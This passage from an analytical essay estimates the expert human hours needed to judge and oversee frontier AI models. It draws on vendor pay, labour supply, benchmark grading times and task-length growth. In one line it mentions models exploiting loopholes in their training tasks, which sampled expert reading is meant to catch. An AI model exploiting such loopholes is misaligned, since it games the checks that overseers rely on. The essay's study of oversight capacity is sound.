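The last row amounts to six people. If following a new proof takes 40 hours, they could referee 37 manuscripts a year. AI systems already produce far more than that. IBTimes UK's *Teenager Builds AI Maths Platform Between Classes* (2026) describes Left to Solve, a site built by an 18-year-old engineering student in France that reports 2,616 AI solutions to maths problems. Checking them at 40 hours each would take about 105,000 hours, more than the 95,000 that all 63 subjects could supply in a year at the same 2%. Many of the solutions are probably shorter than a research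 paper, and formal proofs would cut the time, but someone who knows the subject still has to judge whether a result matters.

Recruiting abroad helps more in some fields than in others. Mercor has advertised for general practitioners based in Ireland, according to Fast Company Middle East, and the World Health Organization counts more than 12 million doctors worldwide. Mathematicians judge proofs by the same standards in every country, but a doctor in Italy may not know American treatment guidelines, and few lawyers there could assess a Delaware merger agreement.

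### People willing to do the work

Foody told Fast Company that developers want three to four times as much expert work as Mercor can supply, according to Dagens PS. If he meant hours, demand is 30 to 40 million hours a year. Between 3 and 4% of American physicians, lawyers and software developers could meet that demand by working five hours a week, without help from any other profession. So even if the claim is true, the professions are large enough, and Mercor's difficulty is in recruiting people.

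There are also reasons to doubt Foody's claim. He sells expert labor, and a shortage makes his network look more valuable to clients and investors. He gave no price, which affects both how many hours clients want and how many experts offer. Some demand may also be counted more than once because, according to Fast Company Middle East, AI companies sometimes order the same kind of data from several vendors and compare the results.

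Foody puts Mercor's network at over 100,000 doctors, lawyers, engineers and researchers, while Mercor claims more than five million "domain experts" on its website. The larger number may include everyone who has ever applied or whose profile the company holds. The 100,000 would then be about 2%, which matches the 1 to 2% of applicants that Mercor says it accepts. Dagens PS reports that Surge AI has hundreds of thousands of gig workers, and Prolific's *Train your models with verified domain expert participants, on demand* advertises over 54,000 specialists. Adding these up would overstate the supply, because one person can register with several vendors.

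Pay is a better indication of scarcity, since a company that can't find enough workers usually offers more. Average pay at Mercor has risen, but advertised pay for doctors and lawyers has barely changed, and pay for general work has fallen. In November 2025 Mercor ended Musen, a project for Meta that had employed more than 5,000 people, and offered the workers similar work at $16 an hour, a cut of $5, according to Briefly's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*, a digest of Business Insider's reporting. Mercor called the information inaccurate without saying which part. Business Insider also reported falling rates at other data-labeling companies. Companies also seem to find extra people for such work easily: a communications expert told Bianet that her project tripled its workforce soon after she joined. There seems to be a surplus of educated generalists and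 a shortage in certain specialties, and an overall ratio of demand to supply doesn't show either.

An expert's main job limits the hours they can offer. Melania Poonacha, a hospital doctor in San Francisco, works 50 to 60 hours a week on night shifts and about ten more for Mercor on her days off, according to El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei*. She probably couldn't double her Mercor hours, however much it paid. Another doctor told Fast Company that Mercor's hourly pay matches what he earns as a physician, so he has no financial reason to shift hours between them. Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Florida, earns as much in 20 hours a week for Mercor as in 40 hours at her job. Pay at Mercor's rates can draw many more hours from a low-paid profession than from a high-paid one.

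Contract terms put some experts off. Advisor Perspectives describes strict non-disclosure agreements that prevent experts from showing a future employer what they did. A physician writing on Mozibox warns that Mercor's contract defines its intellectual property so broadly that it could cover related work experts do in their own time. This matters most to doctors with a start-up or a book in progress, who may be among the most capable. Many universities also limit outside consulting to about a day a week, and law firms often require approval for it. If five developers each barred their experts from working for rivals, the 20,000 physicians in the example would be split into five groups of 4,000, and a subspecialty with 20 willing members would have four for each developer.

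Sudden cancellations make the work hard to rely on. Musen was cancelled soon after contractors heard that it would run until the end of the year. People with a secure job can tolerate this, but it is a good reason not to cut regular hours to make room for AI work.

Layoffs increase the supply of available experts. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that US unemployment reached a four-year high in November 2025, and describes an automotive journalist who turned to Mercor after losing a job he had held for more than 20 years. A weak job market adds journalists, video editors and new graduates to the pool, but few oncologists, and it helps only until the market recovers.

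Developers also face more competition for the same people. Mercor now has over 100 customers, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to NDTV. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, says its corporate clients and the frontier developers draw on the same experts. He told Advisor Perspectives that he plans to grow the contractor base "by many orders of magnitude". Growing it a hundredfold from 30,000 would take three million people, and a thousandfold would take 30 million, over seven times the combined number of physicians, lawyers and software developers in the US. Most of that growth would have to come from ordinary workers who train AI systems as part of their jobs, which is how Foody expects most people to work in ten years.

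### People who can still catch the errors

Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester, trains models for Surge AI. According to Dagens PS, he writes problems he is convinced no model will solve for two years, gives them to the latest version of ChatGPT, and gets the answer in half an hour. Ken Ono of the University of Virginia says in YesPress' *The Professor Who Lost His Race With the Machine* that when he joined the FrontierMath project, he struggled for the first time to write questions that ChatGPT would get wrong.

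Writing a problem that defeats a model is harder than judging the model's answer to it. Grechuk could presumably still tell a right answer from a wrong one, so his story shows a shortage of people who can write the hardest tasks and only suggests a shortage of judges. But developers need both, and writing is becoming less rewarding for those who can do it. circe's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data* describes a student who labels mathematics data on Outlier. The advertised rate was $50 an hour, but half his tasks were reviews at $25, and he earned nothing for a question that the model solved quickly. If all the tasks take the same time, he averages $37.50 an hour when the model solves none of his questions quickly and $25 when it solves half of them quickly. His pay therefore falls as models improve, unless the platform raises its rates.

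*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) collects broader evidence from tests in which models and specialists answer the same questions. On GPQA, the specialists scored 65%, or 74% after excluding mistakes they recognized themselves. The best model scored 39% in 2023, and OpenAI's o3 reached 87.7% by the end of 2024. A Microsoft-affiliated team reported that its AI system diagnosed 80 to 85.5% of 304 published medical cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. That comparison favored the system, because the cases were unusually difficult and the physicians were generalists who couldn't use a search engine or ask a colleague. On GDPval, professionals still won more than half of the comparisons with the best model of 2025.

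With two hours for an AI research task, the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts, but with 32 hours the experts scored twice as high as the agents. These results predate the models of 2026, which can handle much longer tasks, so the point at which experts overtake agents has probably moved.

The GPQA scores show what happens when a judge knows less than the model. If a specialist is right with probability s and the model with probability m, and their mistakes are independent, the share of disagreements in which the model is the one that is right, leaving out those in which both are wrong, is

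**m(1 − s) ÷ [m(1 − s) + s(1 − m)]**

If a specialist answers 74% of questions correctly, a model answers 87.7% correctly, and their errors are independent, the model is right in 71% of the cases where exactly one of them is right. A developer that always sided with the specialist would add more mistakes to the training data than it removed. At a model accuracy of 95%, the share rises to 87%. However, the calculation assumes the specialist answers alone, and a judge who can read the model's reasoning and look things up should do better.

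### Whether the judge has to know more than the model

If Greenblatt is right that most labeling mainly takes decent general judgment, the supply problem is much smaller. Many mistakes in long tasks are lapses, such as a figure that doesn't match the source file or an instruction the model forgot, and a careful reader can catch these without knowing more than the model. Some judgments also concern what people want. A hospital knows what its staff need from a case summary, and better medical knowledge doesn't give a model that information. Margondai and colleagues write that models tend to state wrong answers with high confidence, while human experts usually know the limits of their competence. A judge who is unsure can pass the item to someone better qualified.

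Evidence for the opposing view includes a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), cited by Margondai and colleagues. It found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help when people were better than the AI and hurt when they were worse. Most of the experiments used simpler systems than today's, and their results varied widely, so the size of the effect may be different now.

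Mathematics has the clearest example of work that a careful reader from outside the field can't check. OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for the motion of fluids. Landymore (2026) reported for Futurism that specialists were still working through the proof two weeks later and found it nearly incomprehensible.

Letting judges be less skilled than the model can greatly increase the supply of experts. Suppose that skill at a task follows a bell curve among a million physicians, and 2% of them at every skill level work on oversight five hours a week. The table shows the available hours if judges must be at least as skilled as the model, and if they can be one standard deviation less skilled because judging the task is easier than doing it.

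| Model's skill | Hours a year if the judge must match the model | Hours a year if the judge can be one standard deviation below |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the median physician | 2.5 million | 4.2 million |
| Better than 84% | 790,000 | 2.5 million |
| Better than 97.7% | 114,000 | 790,000 |
| Better than 99.87% | 6,750 | 114,000 |

Giving judges an advantage delays the decline by one row but doesn't stop it, and each further row is harder to offset than the last. Raising pay helps less and less, because doubling the share of willing physicians from 2% to 4% only doubles every number in the table, while one more step in the model's skill can divide the hours by 17. A model's skill varies from task to task, so a developer may run out of judges for written diagnosis while it still has plenty for long treatment plans.

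Greenblatt is probably right about much of the work, especially where the judge checks a model's output against documents or criteria already at hand. But to catch errors that contradict the knowledge of the field, the judge needs that knowledge. Those judgments determine whether a model has really reached a new level of skill, and hiring more people from the middle of the profession would add hours without making the judgments more reliable.

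### Where future experts come from

If AI takes over the junior work that specialists learn from, fewer people will be able to check AI's work later, a problem that Catalini and colleagues call the "Missing Junior Loop". Wright (2026), in *Mathematics Just Got Its First Taste of the AI Job-Pocalypse*, reports that some mathematicians already think their field faces an uncertain future, which could discourage students even where jobs remain. Tufts University projects that 9.3 million American jobs could disappear within two to five years, with 55% of programming jobs at risk, according to Dagens PS. These figures are forecasts of exposure, though, and Margondai and colleagues find that a shift in human roles is barely visible so far in workplace data.

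A drop in junior hiring would take a long time to reduce the number of senior specialists. Suppose a career lasts 35 years and a person can judge frontier work after 14, the average experience of the professionals who wrote GDPval's tasks. The pool is then 21 yearly cohorts. If the number of people entering the profession halved today, the pool would stay the same until 2040 and then shrink by about 2.4% a year. Models improve so much faster than this that the missing juniors would hardly affect oversight in the next decade. The effect also differs by profession, because law and software firms can stop hiring beginners at any time, while doctors still have to complete years of supervised practice to get a license.

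Experienced people could lose skill sooner than that. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied clinics that introduced an AI tool for spotting adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, during colonoscopies. Afterward, experienced doctors found adenomas in 22.4% of the procedures they did without the tool, down from 28.4% before. Critics point out that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect the detection rate, that only 19 doctors took part, and that the number of adenomas found per procedure didn't fall significantly. The evidence from airline pilots is stronger. Automation left their manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to diagnose a failure and decide what to do next, and that ability is closer to what an expert uses when judging a model's work.

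Studies of older tools mostly found the opposite. Reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies found that calculators improved students' problem-solving. Margondai and colleagues think the effect of current AI is still an open question because a chatbot, unlike a calculator, can also do the student's reasoning. If doctors do lose skill by using AI, the specialists who use it most in their main jobs would be the first to become less reliable at judging it, and a license check wouldn't show the change. Vendors would have to retest the experts they already employ, without AI help, on cases with known answers.

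## Estimates of total expert hours

No developer, vendor or research group appears to have published an estimate of the total human hours needed to oversee a frontier model. Published counts cover only parts of the work, such as the 919 hours that Shah and colleagues' clinicians spent on rubrics, or the 2.5 million hours a quarter that Foody gives for Mercor's network. The totals below are new calculations from published figures and stated assumptions. One estimate divides what vendors pay by the hourly rate, and the other adds up the work a developer needs.

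### Hours implied by payments

Mercor says it pays its experts $4 million a day. At $111 an hour, the average on its page for applicants, that buys about 36,000 hours a day. This adds up to 13.2 million hours a year (6,600 full-time years) if it applies to every day, or 9.4 million hours (4,700 full-time years) if it applies only to 260 working days. Foody's figure of 2.5 million hours a quarter, or 10 million a year, is close enough to both to suggest that the order of magnitude is right.

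The $4 million figure is from mid-2026, and Mercor has grown since. Investors valued it at $20 billion in November, twice its October 2025 valuation, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026). Its sales reached $250 million in its best recent month. At that rate, if experts receive 65% of sales and earn $111 an hour, they work about 17.6 million hours a year.

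Depue estimates market-wide spending across vendors at roughly $7 billion a year. If vendors pay out 65% of that at $100 an hour, it covers 45.5 million hours, or about 23,000 full-time years.

| Basis | Hours a year | Full-time years |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor, $4 million on 260 working days, $111 an hour | 9.4 million | 4,700 |
| Mercor, Foody's quarterly count times four | 10 million | 5,000 |
| Mercor, $4 million on all 365 days, $111 an hour | 13.2 million | 6,600 |
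| Mercor, $250 million of monthly sales, 65% share, $111 an hour | 17.6 million | 8,800 |
| All vendors, $7 billion, 65% share, $100 an hour | 45.5 million | 22,750 |
| All vendors, same spending, $31 an hour | 147 million | 73,000 |

The last row uses the average pay of AI trainers in general. This lower rate more than triples the hours for the same spending, so an estimate based on payments can't be more accurate than the hourly rate it assumes.

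Mercor's paid hours have grown more slowly than the length of the tasks models can do. In October 2025 the company was reportedly paying more than 30,000 contractors a total of $1.5 million a day, or about $50 each per day, according to Marketing AI Institute's *What Mercor's $10B Valuation Could Mean for the Future of Work*. Mercor (2026) reported paying over $2 million a day by March 2026. If average pay in October was already the $86 an hour that Mercor gave in January, paid hours rose from about 17,400 a day to 36,000 in about nine months. If the length of tasks models can do doubles every four months, it would have grown nearly fivefold in that time. Some of Mercor's growth probably came from clients who left Scale AI, so paid hours across the industry may have grown even more slowly.

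### How much of the paid time is expert oversight

Many of the 45.5 million hours don't come from experts. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026), which summarizes an essay by the Yale researcher Julián Posada, reports that Scale AI's platform Outlier advertises up to $180 an hour for US physicians who evaluate AI answers, up to $12.50 for work in Swahili in Tanzania, and up to $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines. At these maximum rates, one hour of a physician's pay would cover 24 hours of work in Tagalog.

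A small share of the spending can account for most of the hours when it goes to lower-paid workers. If a fifth of what vendors pay out went to general workers at $20 an hour and the rest to specialists at $111, the general workers would put in 45.5 million hours and the specialists 32.8 million.

Much of the specialists' time isn't spent on oversight either. For example, a lawyer who drafts the emails for an imaginary shipping dispute is building a training environment. Some experts answer surveys about their occupations, and some work for companies that have nothing to do with frontier models. Part of Depue's $7 billion pays for software rather than people's time.

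Nobody publishes a breakdown of the hours, so any correction is a guess. If specialists spent 60% of their 32.8 million hours judging AI work or writing tasks and criteria, and 80% of those hours were sound, about 15.7 million hours would remain, a third of the original estimate.

Estimates based on payments also leave out some hours. Plaintiffs in a Texas lawsuit accuse Mercor of deducting hours before it pays, according to Infobae, and some contractors work off the clock to meet time limits. Payments to vendors also exclude the work of doctors, security specialists and researchers on developers' own payrolls.

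### One developer's hours, counted from the work

If a developer commissioned 100,000 training tasks in a year, the tasks would take a million hours at 10 hours each, as in Mercor's pricing example, or four million at 40 hours each, as in FrontierCode. The assumed number of tasks could be much too low, since Foody has said that some developers might buy 50,000 a month, or too high if models write most of them.

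Next, suppose that models make 10 million attempts at these tasks, or 100 per task, and that experts spend 109 minutes on each one they read, as GDPval's graders did. Reading 0.1% of the attempts would take about 18,000 hours, and reading 10% would take about 1.8 million.

Reading a random 0.1% of the attempts, or 10,000, is enough to measure an overall error rate of 5% with a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, but it would leave at least 90% of the tasks with no attempts read. Reading 10% allows ten attempts per task, which would usually expose a loophole that the model exploits in a fifth of its attempts.

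Human reading would cost the developer more than computing if people read more than about 2.4% of the attempts. At the half a million tokens per attempt and $15 per million tokens that Erdil and colleagues assume, computing for the 10 million attempts costs $75 million. Reading 0.1% of the attempts would cost about $3 million, and reading 10% would cost about $310 million.

Grading one model on GDPval's 220 public tasks, with nine comparisons per task, takes about 3,600 hours, so a developer that grades ten models a year needs 36,000. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* finds that 29 benchmarks cover 924 of the 18,797 tasks that make up American jobs in O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database. GDPval's public set covers 208 such job tasks, according to Patwardhan and colleagues, so grading takes about 17 hours per job task. At that rate, testing one model on all 18,797 would take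 about 325,000 hours, or 160 full-time years. The total would be lower without the many physical tasks that wouldn't be given to a chatbot. It would be higher with more test items per job task, which may be needed because a single item is weak evidence of how well a model does the task.

| Work in one year | Low assumption | Hours | High assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing 100,000 training tasks | 10 hours each | 1,000,000 | 40 hours each | 4,000,000 |
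| Reading 10 million attempts | 0.1% | 18,000 | 10% | 1,817,000 |
| Grading models on a broad test | 1 model | 3,600 | 10 models | 36,000 |
| Total | | 1.02 million | | 5.85 million |
| Full-time years | | 511 | | 2,926 |
| Cost to the developer at $171 an hour | | $174 million | | $1.0 billion |

The low total looks too small to match what developers buy now. Six developers at that level would use about six million hours a year, while Mercor alone sells about 10 million. Makers of foundation models accounted for 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026. Six developers at the high total would use 35 million hours, which fits the estimate for the whole market. The true figure could still be near the low total if most paid hours go to work not in the table.

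A large developer can afford either total. Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, according to an estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). If it spent twice that over the full year, the low total of expert hours would cost 1.5% as much as the computing, and the high total 8%.

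### Two years ahead

If task length doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold in two years. The average public GDPval task would go from 404 minutes to 431 hours, about two and a half months of full-time work. The hours spent on judgments would change by

**hours in two years = hours today × 2^(24e ÷ d) ÷ A**

where e is the checking exponent, d is the number of months in which task length doubles, and A is the assistance factor. Without AI help, a judgment would take 109 minutes at an exponent of 0, 14.5 hours at 0.5 and 116 hours at 1.

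The table starts from 100,000 judgments a year, which is 1% of the 10 million attempts. These judgments take about 182,000 hours today and cost the developer $31 million. Each column assumes that AI help speeds up the work by a different factor, and each cell gives the hours per year, the full-time years and the developer's cost. A factor of 1.5 is in the middle of what timed experiments have found on short tasks, while no experiment has come close to 4 or 8.

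| Checking exponent | No assistance | Factor of 1.5 | Factor of 4 | Factor of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 182,000 (91 years, $31 million) | 121,000 (61 years, $21 million) | 45,000 (23 years, $8 million) | 23,000 (11 years, $4 million) |
| 0.5 | 1.45 million (727 years, $248 million) | 969,000 (484 years, $165 million) | 363,000 (182 years, $62 million) | 182,000 (91 years, $31 million) |
| 1 | 11.6 million (5,813 years, $1.99 billion) | 7.75 million (3,876 years, $1.32 billion) | 2.9 million (1,453 years, $496 million) | 1.45 million (727 years, $248 million) |

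Adding 0.1 to the exponent multiplies the hours by 1.5, so the help experts get from current tools would offset an error of only 0.1 in the exponent. At an exponent of 1.2, experts would need 26.7 million hours without that help.

The dollar amounts assume that experts still earn $111 an hour. The judgments would cost far more if they required experts who command the highest advertised rates. At the same payout share, the 11.6 million hours would cost about $3 billion at $170 an hour, which PYMNTS lists for a condensed matter physicist, and $7.2 billion at $400 an hour, which it lists for a civil rights attorney. Hiring thousands of such experts at once would probably push rates up further.

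Liang's model casts doubt on the middle row. It predicts that human effort is either proportional to the size of a task or constant, with nothing in between, though Liang calls this prediction "the one most likely to be wrong". If it is right, an exponent of 0.5 could only describe a mixture, in which a program checks some items with a fixed amount of human time and people inspect the rest in full. The average judgment would take eight times as long if only 11% of the items needed full inspection, and 32.5 times as long if half of them did.

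His simulations also suggest that a more capable agent that corrects most of its own errors might lower human effort from 0.841 to 0.360 units per decision, a factor of 2.3. If effort grew in proportion to task length (an exponent of 1), less than five months of growth in task length would offset this illustrative reduction.

The grid leaves out task writing, which is the largest item in the total today. Part of that work grows with task length regardless of the checking exponent, because an expert who writes a reference solution has to do the task. Suppose a training task takes 10 hours to write, including two for the solution, and the other eight don't grow. After two years, the solution takes 128 hours and writing the whole task takes 136, so 100,000 tasks would take 13.6 million hours, more than any cell in the grid. A developer that asked for a solution to only one task in ten would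 need 2.08 million hours.

Combining this less time-consuming way of writing tasks with 100,000 judgments, ten graded models and an assistance factor of 1.5 gives a total for one developer.

| Hours per year | Today, no assistance | In two years, e = 0 | In two years, e = 0.5 | In two years, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing tasks | 1,000,000 | 2,080,000 | 2,080,000 | 2,080,000 |
| Reading training attempts | 182,000 | 121,000 | 969,000 | 7,750,000 |
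| Grading ten models | 36,000 | 24,000 | 192,000 | 1,530,000 |
| Total | 1.22 million | 2.23 million | 3.24 million | 11.4 million |
| Full-time years | 609 | 1,113 | 1,620 | 5,683 |
| Cost to the developer | $208 million | $380 million | $553 million | $1.94 billion |

The total nearly doubles even if checking time doesn't grow at all. At an exponent of 0.5, the total grows 2.7-fold, and task writing still accounts for about two thirds of it. Judging becomes the larger part only as the exponent approaches 1.

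### Which totals exceed the supply of experts

If 2% of American physicians, lawyers and software developers worked five hours a week, they would supply 20 million hours a year. At an exponent of 1, five AI developers that each needed 100,000 judgments would require 58 million hours unaided, 39 million with an assistance factor of 1.5, and 14.5 million with a factor of 4, so only the last would fit within that supply. At an exponent of 0.5 or less, every cell in the grid would fit.

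The 20 million is not a hard limit, since vendors also recruit in other professions and countries. But 58 million hours is more than the 45.5 million that all vendors combined seem to buy today from experts and non-experts.

Narrow fields would run short of expert time much sooner. A medical subspecialty with 1,000 members could supply 5,000 hours a year. If 1% of one developer's judgments needed that subspecialty, the developer would need about 9,700 hours a year at an exponent of 0.5 and an assistance factor of 1.5, and 77,500 at an exponent of 1.

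Experts good enough to judge the model may be scarce even in large professions. If a model outperforms 97.7% of physicians and its judges have to match it, the same 2% participation yields about 114,000 hours a year. If a tenth of the developer's judgments were medical, the developer would need 97,000 of those hours at an exponent of 0.5, leaving too few for a second developer.

Spending could grow to cover more hours than experts can supply. The $100 billion a year that Depue forecasts for 2030 would buy 650 million hours if the share paid to experts stayed the same and they earned $100 an hour. Supplying those hours would take 2.6 million people working five hours a week, equal to about two thirds of the physicians, lawyers and software developers in the US. Much of the money would therefore have to go to licensed archives, software or higher pay.

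### Which assumption moves the total most

The next table starts from the grid's middle case of 969,000 hours (an exponent of 0.5 and an assistance factor of 1.5) and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Range | Hours at the two ends | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts that experts read | 0.1% to 10% | 97,000 to 9.7 million | 100 |
| Checking exponent | 0 to 1 | 121,000 to 7.75 million | 64 |
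| Assistance factor | 4 to 1 | 363,000 to 1.45 million | 4 |
| Months for task length to double | 6 to 3 | 484,000 to 1.94 million | 4 |
| Minutes per judgment today | 30 to 109 | 267,000 to 969,000 | 3.6 |
| Judges per attempt | 1 to 3 | 969,000 to 2.9 million | 3 |

The share of attempts that experts read has the largest effect on total expert hours, but the developer chooses it. Of the factors nobody can choose, the checking exponent has the largest effect, and no one has measured it for professional work. The range for AI help is narrow by comparison.

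The effect of the task-length doubling time on judging hours also depends on the checking exponent. At an exponent of 0, the doubling time has no effect, while at 1, a doubling time of three months instead of six raises judging hours 16-fold. Research on how fast task length grows is therefore much less useful to a developer that doesn't know its checking exponent.

The table omits hourly pay because pay affects the cost but not the hours. The median rates that AITraining.jobs lists for law, medicine and finance range from $24 to $300 an hour. At those rates, the middle case would cost from about $36 million to $447 million, but people paid $24 an hour are probably not doing the same work as those paid $300.

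### Where the projection breaks

The growth in task length may slow. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) fits straight lines to the logarithm of METR's time horizons and extrapolates them to estimate when they would reach a workday of 8 hours, a workweek of 40, a workmonth of 167 and a workyear of 2,000. Its uncertainty bands leave out any error from METR's choice of tasks. It also omits models with horizons above 16 hours, so no measurement supports the trend beyond that length. Going from a workday to a workyear would take about eight doublings, or 32 months at the four-month pace.

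Other methods give slower growth in task length. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates how long tasks take people from models' performance on them, without timing anyone, and finds a doubling time of about six months. Task length would then grow 16-fold in two years instead of 64-fold. At an exponent of 1, the 100,000 judgments would take 2.9 million hours unaided instead of 11.6 million, the same reduction as an assistance factor of 4.

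A time horizon also describes the longest tasks a model can do about half the time, while a developer can keep judging shorter ones. If a tenth of the judged tasks became 64 times as long and the rest didn't change, average checking time would grow 7.3-fold at an exponent of 1, where checking time is proportional to completion time. In GDPval's public set, the median task takes 5 hours and a quarter take 10 hours or more, according to Patwardhan and colleagues. The mean is 9.49 hours, so the longest quarter must account for at least 54% of all completion time. At an exponent of 1, a developer that sampled fewer of those long tasks would therefore cut its checking hours by a larger percentage than its judgments.

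Developers will also have fewer attempts to judge if longer attempts use more computing. If the tokens per attempt grew in proportion to task length, an attempt that costs $7.50 now would cost $480 in two years. Ten million attempts would then cost $4.8 billion, about 40% of what Anthropic appears to spend on training and research computing in a year. A developer that instead quadrupled its spending on attempts from $75 million to $300 million could run 625,000 attempts. Judging 1% of those, or 6,250 attempts, would take 727,000 hours unaided at an exponent of 1, a sixteenth of the grid's figure.

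Task length cancels out in this calculation, because each attempt costs 64 times as much to run and takes 64 times as long to check. If the developer reads the same share of attempts, expert hours grow only as fast as the computing budget. Cheaper tokens would increase the hours. If the price fell tenfold, the same $300 million would pay for 6.25 million attempts, and reading 1% of them would take 7.3 million hours.

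Fewer judgments also mean weaker evidence about each field. The 6,250 judgments would give an overall error rate of 5% a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. Dividing them evenly among GDPval's 44 occupations would leave 142 for each and raise the standard error to 1.8 points. The developer could then easily mistake an error rate of 3% in radiology or contract law for one of 7%.
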